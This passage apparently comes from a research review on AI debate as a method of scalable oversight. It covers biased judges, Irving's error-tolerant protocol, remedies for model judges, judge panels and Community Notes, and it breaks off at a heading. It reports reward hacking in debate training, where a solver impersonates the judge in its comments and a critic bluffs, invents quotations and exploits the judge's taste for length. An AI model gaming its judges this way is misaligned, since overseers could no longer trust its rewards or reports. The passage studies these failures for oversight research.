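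Kovařík and Carey assumed a judge who starts with accurate prior beliefs and updates on them correctly. They left biased judges for later work and warned that, with such a judge, failures they had found only in worst cases might become normal. They suggested modelling a biased judge by giving her the wrong prior. In the table above, this would have the same effect as a fixed *m*, since both add a constant to the sum. Their reward would also lead both debaters to announce the judge's biased conclusion. If the evidence favours the truth 3 to 1 and her *m* is 1.5 against it, each debater's best answer is a probability of 0.40, although an unbiased reading gives 0.75.

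One proposed warning sign that a debate is failing to track the truth is that reversing the order of the speakers makes a large difference to the rewards. This would not detect the judge's preference, because when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their order makes no difference whether or not the judge has a preference.

### Letting the sceptic overrule the judge

A debate's rules could allow for the judge's errors instead of trying to outweigh them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from debates that break a large claim into small questions for people to answer. Earlier theory relied on the assumption that the whole procedure gives a safe result with the answers people actually provide. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replaces this with a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though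 nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions, and his answers to those questions will replace the human's. Alice wins only if her argument holds up whichever answers Bob chooses to replace.

This works because the judge's real mistakes fit within Bob's allowance, so Bob could choose to correct exactly those mistakes. If Alice wins against every choice Bob could make, she would also have won with all the mistakes corrected, so her claim is sound.

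Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case is a chain of five steps, he wins by overruling one. If it depends on a majority of 301 answers, and 260 support her, he can overrule 100 and she still has a majority with 160.

The protection only stops a dishonest Alice from winning because the judge likes her false claim. An honest Alice whose claim the judge dislikes is worse off than before and loses if her argument is fragile, because the judge's mistakes already count against her and Bob can then overrule further answers.

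Irving points out that the fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People may rarely be wrong on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that people usually get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

Bob also can't list every question he would overrule. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim but before the debate begins. The protocol asks Cliff about each question separately, and tests him on a random sample to check that he doesn't overrule too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this. The guarantee assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure what happens without it.

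### Can anyone know ε?

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known answers to check against. He also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. His example replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no algorithm can determine in general. Alice says that a certain program stops but can't prove it. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Wei Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies to human questions.

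Irving replied to the first objection with two suggestions. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and estimate ε from how often ordinary answers differ from those. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. He didn't address the oracle example.

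That example is probably too pessimistic for claims that draw on many separate kinds of evidence, because Bob would need to use up his allowance in many places. It fits better when all the relevant evidence lies in one small area, as it often does in political disputes.

### When the errors share a topic

Errors caused by people's preferences are concentrated on the topics they have preferences about. Suppose 2% of all questions are politically contested, and people are wrong on 30% of those but on only 0.5% of the rest. Their overall error rate is then about 1.1%, and a developer could truthfully set ε at that level. But 1.1% of all questions is equal in number to more than half of the contested ones. In a debate about immigration, Bob could use his whole allowance on contested questions. If Alice needed a majority of those answers, she would lose even if every one of them supported her.

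The developer could instead measure ε on contested questions alone, which would make it 30%. Suppose the correct answer to every contested question supports Alice. The judge gets 30% of them wrong, which leaves her with 70%, and Bob overrules another 30%, which leaves her with 40%. She loses a majority vote even though every correct answer supports her. Under these assumptions, she can't win once people are wrong on a quarter or more of the questions. If the developer picks a smaller ε to let her win, it will be lower than the judge's error rate, so a dishonest Alice could win too.

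In the COVID-19 experiment, human judges were still wrong on 30% of claims after a debate. That error rate may be too pessimistic for a longer debate, which ends on small questions that should be easier to judge than whole claims.

Irving's first suggestion would also underestimate ε on these topics. A larger team with more time will catch the judge's careless mistakes, but if its members share her politics, they will tend to repeat her biased ones, and the two sets of answers will agree. Expertise may not help either, since the professional judges in Kahan and colleagues' experiment divided much as the public did on matters outside the law. In another comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley argued for a more detailed theory of human error that covers the predictable mistakes manipulation can produce. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, also call for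 research on biased judgement and contested values, which they count among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### Penalising fragile arguments

A newer protocol also rewards robust arguments but relies more heavily on the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can then choose one of these for further debate or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them, in which case she loses.

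Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 do, her opponent Bob can object that a single mistake would reverse her conclusion. If she says that two-thirds do and her conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one at random from those she counted in her favour and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misdescribed one, without knowing in advance where the lie is. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the previous protocol of this kind could not guarantee.

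The proof assumes that the human answers the last small question correctly. If the debate goes through three levels, a dishonest Alice may lose as few as 1 run in 64, or 1.6%, so developers have to repeat it many times to catch her. If the judge dislikes Alice's conclusion and wrongly rejects 2% of the small claims that reach her, an honest Alice loses 2% of runs, which looks no better than a dishonest Alice's record. Repeating the debate can expose a dishonest Alice only if the judge's errors make an honest Alice lose less often than a dishonest one.

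### Training against a judge with exploitable errors

Liu and colleagues showed that style alone can sway human verdicts, and debaters in training could learn to exploit this kind of weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition-style mathematics problems to test whether an opponent can keep such a weakness from corrupting the training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task better.

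The researchers trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that went against the solver. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

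Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline scored 72.6% and a model trained directly on the correct answers scored 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

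The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

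When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

These results support debate on questions where a critic can point to a specific mistake, which in mathematics can settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues did not test value judgements, where they expect a model judge to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. The errors they corrected also differed in kind from *m*. A word limit can remove the advantage that a taste for long critiques gives to whoever writes more, but a preference for one answer helps the debater arguing for it however short the speeches are.

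In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although the same model easily learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy. The judge had no known stake in any of the answers, so a judge who wanted one of them to be true could be even harder to convince.

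## Can one judge be made to weigh both sides more evenly?

An honest debater has to overcome the judge's preference term *m*, so reducing *m* can help as much as finding stronger evidence. If *m* against the truth falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the arguments need to favour the truth by only about 1.6 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. There is little evidence for the obvious remedy, which is to ask the judge to be fair, as courts do with jurors.

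### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested two instructions for reducing bias in how people assess evidence on issues like capital punishment, which two of them had studied in the 1979 experiment. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider how they would have judged each study if it had produced the opposite result. The request for fairness did little, but considering the opposite reduced the bias. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility also worked better than a request for fairness.

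Someone who dismisses an unwelcome study usually thinks she has found real flaws in it. Kunda called this an illusion of objectivity, and it explains why asking her to be fair changes so little, since she believes she already is. Considering the opposite can show her otherwise by giving her a comparison. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment reads that neighbouring states with and without the penalty have similar murder rates. She objects that the states differ in other ways, and counts the study as only 1.5 to 1 against deterrence. If she then imagines that the same comparison had found deterrence, she may realise she would have counted it as 3 to 1 in favour. The two weights differ by 0.69 in log-odds, and she can now correct for the difference.

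It is better to ask a judge how much the opposite result would have changed her belief than how good she would have thought the study, because an unbiased judge can reasonably think less of a source that contradicts her and still give its message the same weight. Even then, the two results needn't carry equal weight. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so finding no effect may be weaker evidence than finding one.

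Direct replications of the 1984 experiments are hard to find. *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) is the closest test here, and it concerns how a suggested number influences people's estimates. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. A second study found that the effects of the number and of the opposing arguments were additive. If this held for *m*, considering the opposite would subtract a fixed amount from it, which might be too little for a committed partisan and too much for an unbiased judge.

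In a debate, one debater already argues against whatever the judge believes. However, the debate doesn't make the judge ask whether she would have accepted an argument of the same quality for the other answer. Developers could add that question just before the verdict, but they would need to test whether it affects the verdict. The 1984 experiment on evidence measured how people assessed studies, and people can call an argument weak and still move toward its conclusion.

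### Paying for accuracy

Some partisan survey answers may not reflect what people believe. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. Some of them may believe it, while others may know that it fell, or not know either way, and say it rose to criticise a Democratic president. An ordinary survey can't distinguish these groups, because respondents lose nothing by giving a wrong answer.

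In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Without the payment for "don't know", someone with no idea of the answer loses nothing by guessing in her party's favour. They found that people often recognised their own ignorance, so part of the gap came from people who had no firm belief to defend.

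Supporters of the president's party tend to describe economic conditions more favourably than others do. In two nationally representative surveys, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015, *You Cannot be Serious*) either paid people for accurate answers or showed them an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both significantly reduced partisan differences, by about half according to an earlier abstract of the study reproduced in Washington Monthly. Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion.

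The difference in tasks may explain why an appeal for accuracy worked in these surveys when a request for fairness did little in 1984. Many survey respondents already had a better answer, or could have worked one out, and only needed a reason to give it. The 1984 participants, who read studies of capital punishment, had to notice a bias in their own reasoning, and people can want to be accurate without knowing where their bias is.

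Payments also affect how people judge news. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. When they instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

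These results suggest that a sizeable part of measured partisan bias is a show of loyalty. If half of the 9.3-point gap in Stagnaro and colleagues' misread tables were a show of loyalty, the *m* that describes honest misjudgement would be about 0.09 instead of 0.19. The true share for that task is unknown, and it probably varies with the question. A later study, described in Dolan (2020), *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, concluded that partisan disagreements about facts mostly reflect genuine differences in belief. The gap that remains when people are paid needn't be motivated reasoning either, because Democrats and Republicans may have read different news.

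Payment can also fail to remove all of the show. Suppose a judge gives her party's answer a probability *p*, and giving that answer brings her satisfaction worth *k* dollars. If the bonus for a correct verdict is *B*, she will pick the other answer only when

*B*(1 − 2*p*) > *k*

With a bonus of $0.50 and a *p* of 0.20, an honest verdict earns her 30 cents more on average than a loyal one. At a *p* of 0.45, it earns her only 5 cents more. Payment therefore does least to discourage loyal verdicts in close debates, which are also where a judge's attitudes change the most verdicts. Payment also doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Liu and colleagues paid their judges a $0.50 bonus for naming the real culprit, and rhetoric still swayed them. The study had no unpaid group, so we can't tell whether the bonus helped.

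A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's wish to show loyalty as easily as a sincere bias, since both lead to the same verdict and the same reward for the debater. But a developer can reduce displays of loyalty without changing what the judge believes, for example by explaining that the verdict is a factual judgement and keeping the verdict private.

### When readers choose the speakers

Several research groups have built AI debates to make readers consider opposing views, without asking them for a verdict. Shi, Liu and colleagues (*Argumentative Experience*, 2024) analysed data from 39 of the 40 people they recruited at a university. Each participant explored eight topics, such as abortion and universal basic income. For four topics, GPT-4 generated characters with different professions and viewpoints, who took turns debating. For the other four, participants used a search engine that showed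 supporting and opposing passages side by side. An eye tracker recorded what they read, and they gave their position and confidence before and after.

The debates did no better than the search engine. After adjusting for text length and the number of characters on each side, participants spent 52% of their reading time on opposing content in the debates and 54% in the search results. Shi and colleagues scored belief change by multiplying the number of steps a participant moved from their initial position on a five-point scale by their average confidence, rated from 1 to 5. The average score was 0.40 for debate and 0.47 for search, each equivalent to less than a sixth of a step for someone with moderate confidence. All of these differences could be due to chance, and the study had too few participants to detect a small advantage for either system.

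One explanation is that participants could choose which characters spoke. On average, they picked about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who picked a larger share of opponents changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), although open-minded people may simply do both. Some participants heard only their own side, and Shi and colleagues had to exclude those sessions from the main comparison, so the averages overstate how balanced the reading was. Yet many participants said in interviews that they had deliberately looked for both sides. People may therefore pick mostly speakers who agree with them even while trying to be balanced, which would help explain why asking for fairness achieves so little.

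The study's abstract reports one benefit, a "buffering effect" for people with a strong general tendency toward confirmation bias. These people read less opposing content, but the link seemed weaker in the debates. The evidence for this is slight, with p = 0.085 for reading time and p = 0.15 for the number of times their eyes settled on the text.

Debate as a method of oversight avoids the problem of choice because the judge must hear both sides. In the later COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges were more accurate overall after debate than after consultancy. However, the two studies measured different things. Shi and colleagues' questions mostly had no agreed answer, and moving away from one's first view of universal basic income is an improvement only if that view was wrong.

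### Instructions for model judges

Developers can change a model judge's instructions far more easily than a person's habits. The most detailed test of such changes is by Brown and colleagues, whose judges gave up correct verdicts after reading a note that credited the opposite verdict to an expert. They tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion
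- a checklist that made the judge work out the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each
- written guidance that the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs
- a second pass, without tools, that overturned any verdict of failure that didn't cite a specific fault

The last column of the table applies their results to a judge that would be right on 80% of tasks without the note.

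| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 72% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 78% |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | 71% |
| Guidance from past runs | 8% | 13% | 76% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 73% |

None of the remedies restores the 80% that the judge would score without the note. The best choice also depends on the judge. A judge that was right only half the time without the note would score 56% with the note alone, but about 54% with the warning added, because the note would correct more mistakes than it caused.

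The checklist probably did little because it made Sonnet 4.6 look for evidence that it had usually found already, whereas the warning identified the statement to distrust. A vaguer instruction might not have worked as well as the warning. Gupta and colleagues asked their persona models to avoid stereotypes, and this barely helped. Brown and colleagues caution that their results are optimistic because they wrote the warning and the guidance knowing what kind of note the judge would face. In a debate, the misleading claim of authority would come from a debater, in words that nobody could predict.

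Ideally, a remedy would keep the corrections that come from better checking. In about a third of the helpful reversals, the note prompted the judge to make a check it had skipped. In the rest, the verdict became correct without any real improvement in the judge's investigation. Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge should credit a stated verdict only when its own investigation supports it, but they haven't found an instruction that makes a judge do this.

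Other researchers change the model instead of its instructions. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that models' factual accuracy varies widely with the slant of the question, and proposes a correction applied while the model answers. In *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues train models on discussions that give several positions equal room, so that the models give in less to a user's views. A second stage trains the models toward true answers, so the researchers presumably need to know those answers beforehand.

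### Remedies that need no answer key

A developer can't pay a judge for the right verdict if nobody knows what it is, but can mix in questions with known answers and pay only for getting those right. A $5 bonus on one question in ten gives the same average incentive as $0.50 on every question, provided judges can't tell which ones count. On political subjects they often could, because settled facts look different from open disputes, so a partisan could answer the factual questions accurately and still favor their own side on the rest. Paying judges to match one another wouldn't require known answers, but if they all came from one camp, it would resemble what Rathje and colleagues did when they paid people to guess what their allies would like, which made them less accurate.

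No answer key is needed to ask a judge to be accurate or to consider the opposite, to give each side a fixed share of the debate, or to keep earlier verdicts out of a model judge's prompt. UK AISI also lists extra time for reflection as a possibility, though it is unclear whether better verdicts would make up for having fewer of them. In its agenda, UK AISI says a judge should ideally decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, and asks whether people can learn to divide their time this way.

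Developers would still need to check that a remedy works. Greater agreement between judges with opposite preferences would not be enough, because both groups could have moved toward the same mistake. Kahan and colleagues' tables offer a better test, because there is a correct way to read the numbers even if nobody knows whether gun bans reduce crime. A developer could give judges such a table before a debate on gun control, with the column headings swapped for half the judges. The developer could then keep whichever remedy most narrows the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results without lowering overall accuracy. If the judge is a model, the developer could show the two versions to fresh copies of it, so the judge would not have to imagine the opposite result.

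## Do panels of judges with opposing views reach better verdicts?

If a developer combines verdicts from judges with opposing preferences, the judges' biases may cancel out, depending on who is on the panel and which method the developer uses. A simple majority vote works badly when most of the judges lean the same way.

### What a majority vote can't fix

The usual argument for voting is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. The errors of judges who share a bias are not independent, because these judges tend to be wrong on the same questions.

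Suppose each judge is right on 60% of questions. Without a shared bias, she has the same 60% chance on every question. With one, she is right 70% of the time on four questions in five and only 20% of the time on the fifth, where the bias misleads everybody. The table shows how often a majority is right:

| Judges | No shared bias | Shared bias, all questions | Shared bias, affected questions only |
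|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| 7 | 71% | 71% | 3% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 0% |

A developer who tested panels of three or seven would not see the bias in their overall accuracy, because gains on the ordinary questions offset losses on the affected fifth. Larger panels are more likely to be wrong on that fifth, and a dishonest debater that could choose its lie would choose one there. Carro and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Edoardo Baccini and others on people's bias toward their own side. It found that whether the bias stops a group from reaching the truth depends on how strong it is, and that small groups are more likely to reach the truth than large ones.

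Language models often share errors. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on judging whether another model's answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried every three-judge panel from the top five, and voting added only 0.06 percentage points. If three judges with 89% accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97% of the time, so these models must largely have failed on the same questions. Some of the shared failures may be faults in the automatic marking.

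Carro and colleagues found that the three small open models judging their debates shared a bias towards whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma 3 4B's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A majority vote among such judges would side with the first argument even more reliably than a single judge does.

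### Cancelling opposite preferences

A vote records which answer a judge picked but not how close she came to picking the other. If judges report probabilities instead, a developer can convert them to log-odds and average them. The developer should average rather than add because the judges all heard the same debate, and adding would count its arguments once for each judge. The preference term *m* then becomes the average of the judges' preferences, so equal and opposite preferences cancel.

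In the earlier example, the prior odds are even, the arguments favour the truth 3 to 1 and *m* has a size of 1.5. The judge who wants the true answer to be right ends at log-odds of +2.60, and the judge who wants it to be wrong ends at −0.40. Their votes are tied, but their log-odds average 1.10, a probability of 0.75, which is the same result the judge with no preference reached.

The method also works on an unbalanced panel if the imbalance is not too large. If 70 judges in 100 want the answer to be false, a majority vote gets it wrong by 70 to 30. But the average *m* is only −0.6, so the average log-odds are +0.50 and the panel gives the truth a probability of 0.62. With these numbers, the average log-odds stay positive until more than 86 judges in 100 want the answer to be false. A developer who knows each judge's camp could do better by averaging within each camp, then giving the two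 camps equal weight, which brings the probability back to 0.75.

Whether the two camps' biases cancel depends on their being similar in size, and the 51 experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined suggest that those of American liberals and conservatives roughly are. It also depends on judges reporting their confidence honestly. One judge who claims to be 99.9% sure of the false answer contributes log odds of −6.9, enough to outweigh six judges who each give the truth a probability of 0.75. Partisans who want to show loyalty have a reason to exaggerate. The average also includes everyone's prior odds, so it keeps any false belief that both camps hold, along with any preference they share.

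A developer can't reverse a judge's politics, but can offset the bias from argument order by having half of a panel read the debate in one order and half in the other. The order shifted Llama's accuracy by about 0.96 in each direction on the log-odds scale, and without that shift Llama would be right about 66% of the time. For Gemma, the shift was about 0.86. Without it, Gemma would be right about 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so offsetting the bias would leave its verdicts almost useless.

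### Panels of three people

Carro and colleagues tested voting with the human judges from their debates on scientific developments. They took people who had separately read the same debate and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, rather than convening panels to vote. In half of the groups, most members had started with the true general belief about the topic, and in the other half most had started with the false one. The researchers counted each group's votes by simple majority, and then again with more weight given to judges who said they were more confident.

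| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Weighted, most members began with the true belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Weighted, most members began with the false belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction), and no other method tried with human judges reached a higher overall accuracy. But most of the rise came from the debate. Individually, the same people were right about 13 percentage points more often afterwards. Majority voting among three people then exaggerates any distance from 50%, in either direction, so the groups looked worse than their members before the debate and better after it. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, the accuracy of a majority of three independent judges rises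 from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly the increase observed here.

A fairer measure of what voting adds is the difference between groups and single judges after the debate. The 324 people who read a debate and answered again were right 58.6% of the time, so the weighted groups were ahead by about seven points and the unweighted groups by about four. This comparison is rough because only 216 of those people were in the groups. Weighting made little difference, producing a net gain of two correct groups out of 72 both before and after the debate.

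Even with confidence weighting, groups in which most people began with the false belief were wrong more often than right, as Condorcet's condition implies. Weighting would also be riskier on political questions, where partisans may be very confident before anyone speaks.

### When judges talk to each other

Jurors discuss a case as well as vote on it, and discussion might let a judge who noticed a flaw tell the others. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, answer, and then discuss it online for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A single adviser in the same study also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

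In another version, 105 participants each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

By contrast, *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, a 2019 study by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola that Carro and colleagues cite, found that social influence made partisan groups more accurate and less polarized. The results may differ because a group helps most when its members know different things, and Carro's participants had just read six speeches by two capable models and had little knowledge of their own to add.

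The language-model panels in the same study had three or seven judges. Each judge was assigned a true or false belief, with panels split two to one or four to three. The uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge also had a demographic persona.

| Panel | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
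| Three uniform judges, agreement required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three uniform judges | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven uniform judges | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row counts group decisions, and the others count individual judges. Requiring agreement made verdicts significantly worse, mostly in panels where the majority had been right. However, Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed. This happened in 4.1% of cases and could account for most of the five-point fall. The requirement might do much less harm if a developer treated these panels as abstaining instead.

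Models in the minority gave in to the majority more often than the reverse. In uniform panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during an open discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. In uniform panels of seven, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5%) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). In diverse panels of seven, the pattern reversed, to 11.1% and 27.8%.

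The diverse panels' gain in accuracy is at least as likely to have come from their judges' correct initial answers as from their differences of opinion. These panels were right about 60% of the time before the debate, although exactly half of their judges, over all the panels, had an assigned false belief. Some of the models must often have answered from their training despite the falsehood in their prompt. The majority in a diverse panel was therefore more often right, and accuracy rose when other judges conformed to it. A panel of real partisans wouldn't have this advantage unless some of them already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues also point out that they varied the models and the personas together, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered.

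Laddha and colleagues found no benefit from discussion among small models either. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration tested, including one with different kinds of model. On present evidence, developers would do better to collect verdicts separately and combine them by a formula.

### How Community Notes counts agreement

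To give each camp equal weight, a developer has to know who belongs to which camp. Bridging aggregation can infer this from the ratings. It combines ratings so that support from people who usually disagree counts for more than support from one camp. The best-known example is Community Notes, which the social network X began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

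Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the method, which predicts every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's factor and the note's factor are positions on a line, and their product raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain. X shows a note to everyone only if its intercept reaches about 0.40, regardless of how many people liked it.

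A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, subject to penalties that keep the values small. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because a large factor is penalized less than a large intercept, the fit attributes support to viewpoint where possible, and support from one side raises a note's factor much more than its intercept.

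According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the algorithm learns whichever difference between raters best explains their votes. No one labels raters as left-wing or right-wing, but on X the difference it learns closely matches the political divide between left and right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X limits the algorithm to one such difference to avoid overfitting limited data. That one difference may not capture disputes that divide people in other ways, such as by religion or country.

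Suppose 70% of a note's raters belong to one camp and 30% to the other. Note A appeals strongly to the larger camp, and note B appeals moderately to both:

| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All ratings pooled | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 30% | 72% | 60% |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Note A wins a majority-style count by 72% to 65%. We can work through the equation by placing the camps at +1 and −1 on the line, setting the rater intercepts to zero and ignoring the penalties. For note A, the overall mean and the note intercept must then add up to 0.60, and the note factor must be 0.30, which gives 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 for the larger camp and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for the smaller one. For note B, the sum is 0.65 and the factor is zero. The overall mean is the same for both notes, so B has the higher intercept. The penalties lower both intercepts, but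 B stays ahead in this example.

In terms of the log-odds model, the factors absorb a preference that pushes the two camps in opposite directions. A preference that both camps share goes into the note intercept, and the algorithm counts it as quality.

### Accurate when shown, but seldom shown

The evidence on accuracy is good but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. That figure covers notes that raters from both camps accepted, so it doesn't measure how many accurate notes they failed to accept.

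Few notes reach the threshold. Selvam and colleagues found that of the 1.85 million notes written by late January 2025, 7.9% were rated helpful overall, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% were undecided, although 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Disagreement between camps explains only part of this. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown, and Miller and colleagues found in June 2026 that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. But even among human-written notes that had ten ratings or a decision, only 10.4% were shown.

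Collecting ratings also takes time, and a false post may have spread widely before enough people from both camps have seen the correction. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, point out that notes posted later collect fewer ratings, and the penalty on intercepts then holds their scores down because a few ratings can't outweigh it. Delay matters less for debate, since a developer can wait a day for a verdict, but each verdict would need many judges.

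Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, found that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be pushed over the threshold by fewer than ten coordinated ratings each. They report that X has since added defences. Coordinated rating should be less of a risk for a developer who recruits and identifies the judges than for an open platform.

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. Li and Bakker ran one such system from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. In one version of the analysis, the advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters. But X showed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of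 the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this lower rate partly to timing, since X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

By June 2026, an AI writer built by X's own team produced 52% of all the notes shown. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of shown notes had risen by 86% in about a year, though some of that growth might have happened without AI. Their writer resembles a debater trained on a panel's verdicts, because the team trained one of its models on Community Notes data, and the system picks the draft that raters are most likely to find helpful and deletes notes that are doing badly. X also lets more successful AI writers post more. A writer whose notes are shown 10% of the time, after subtracting those that raters reject, may post 50 a day, and at 20% it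 may post 500. The team measures results by what raters accept, so its figures can't show whether notes stayed as accurate as earlier ones when a system was optimising for acceptance.

### Truth or acceptability

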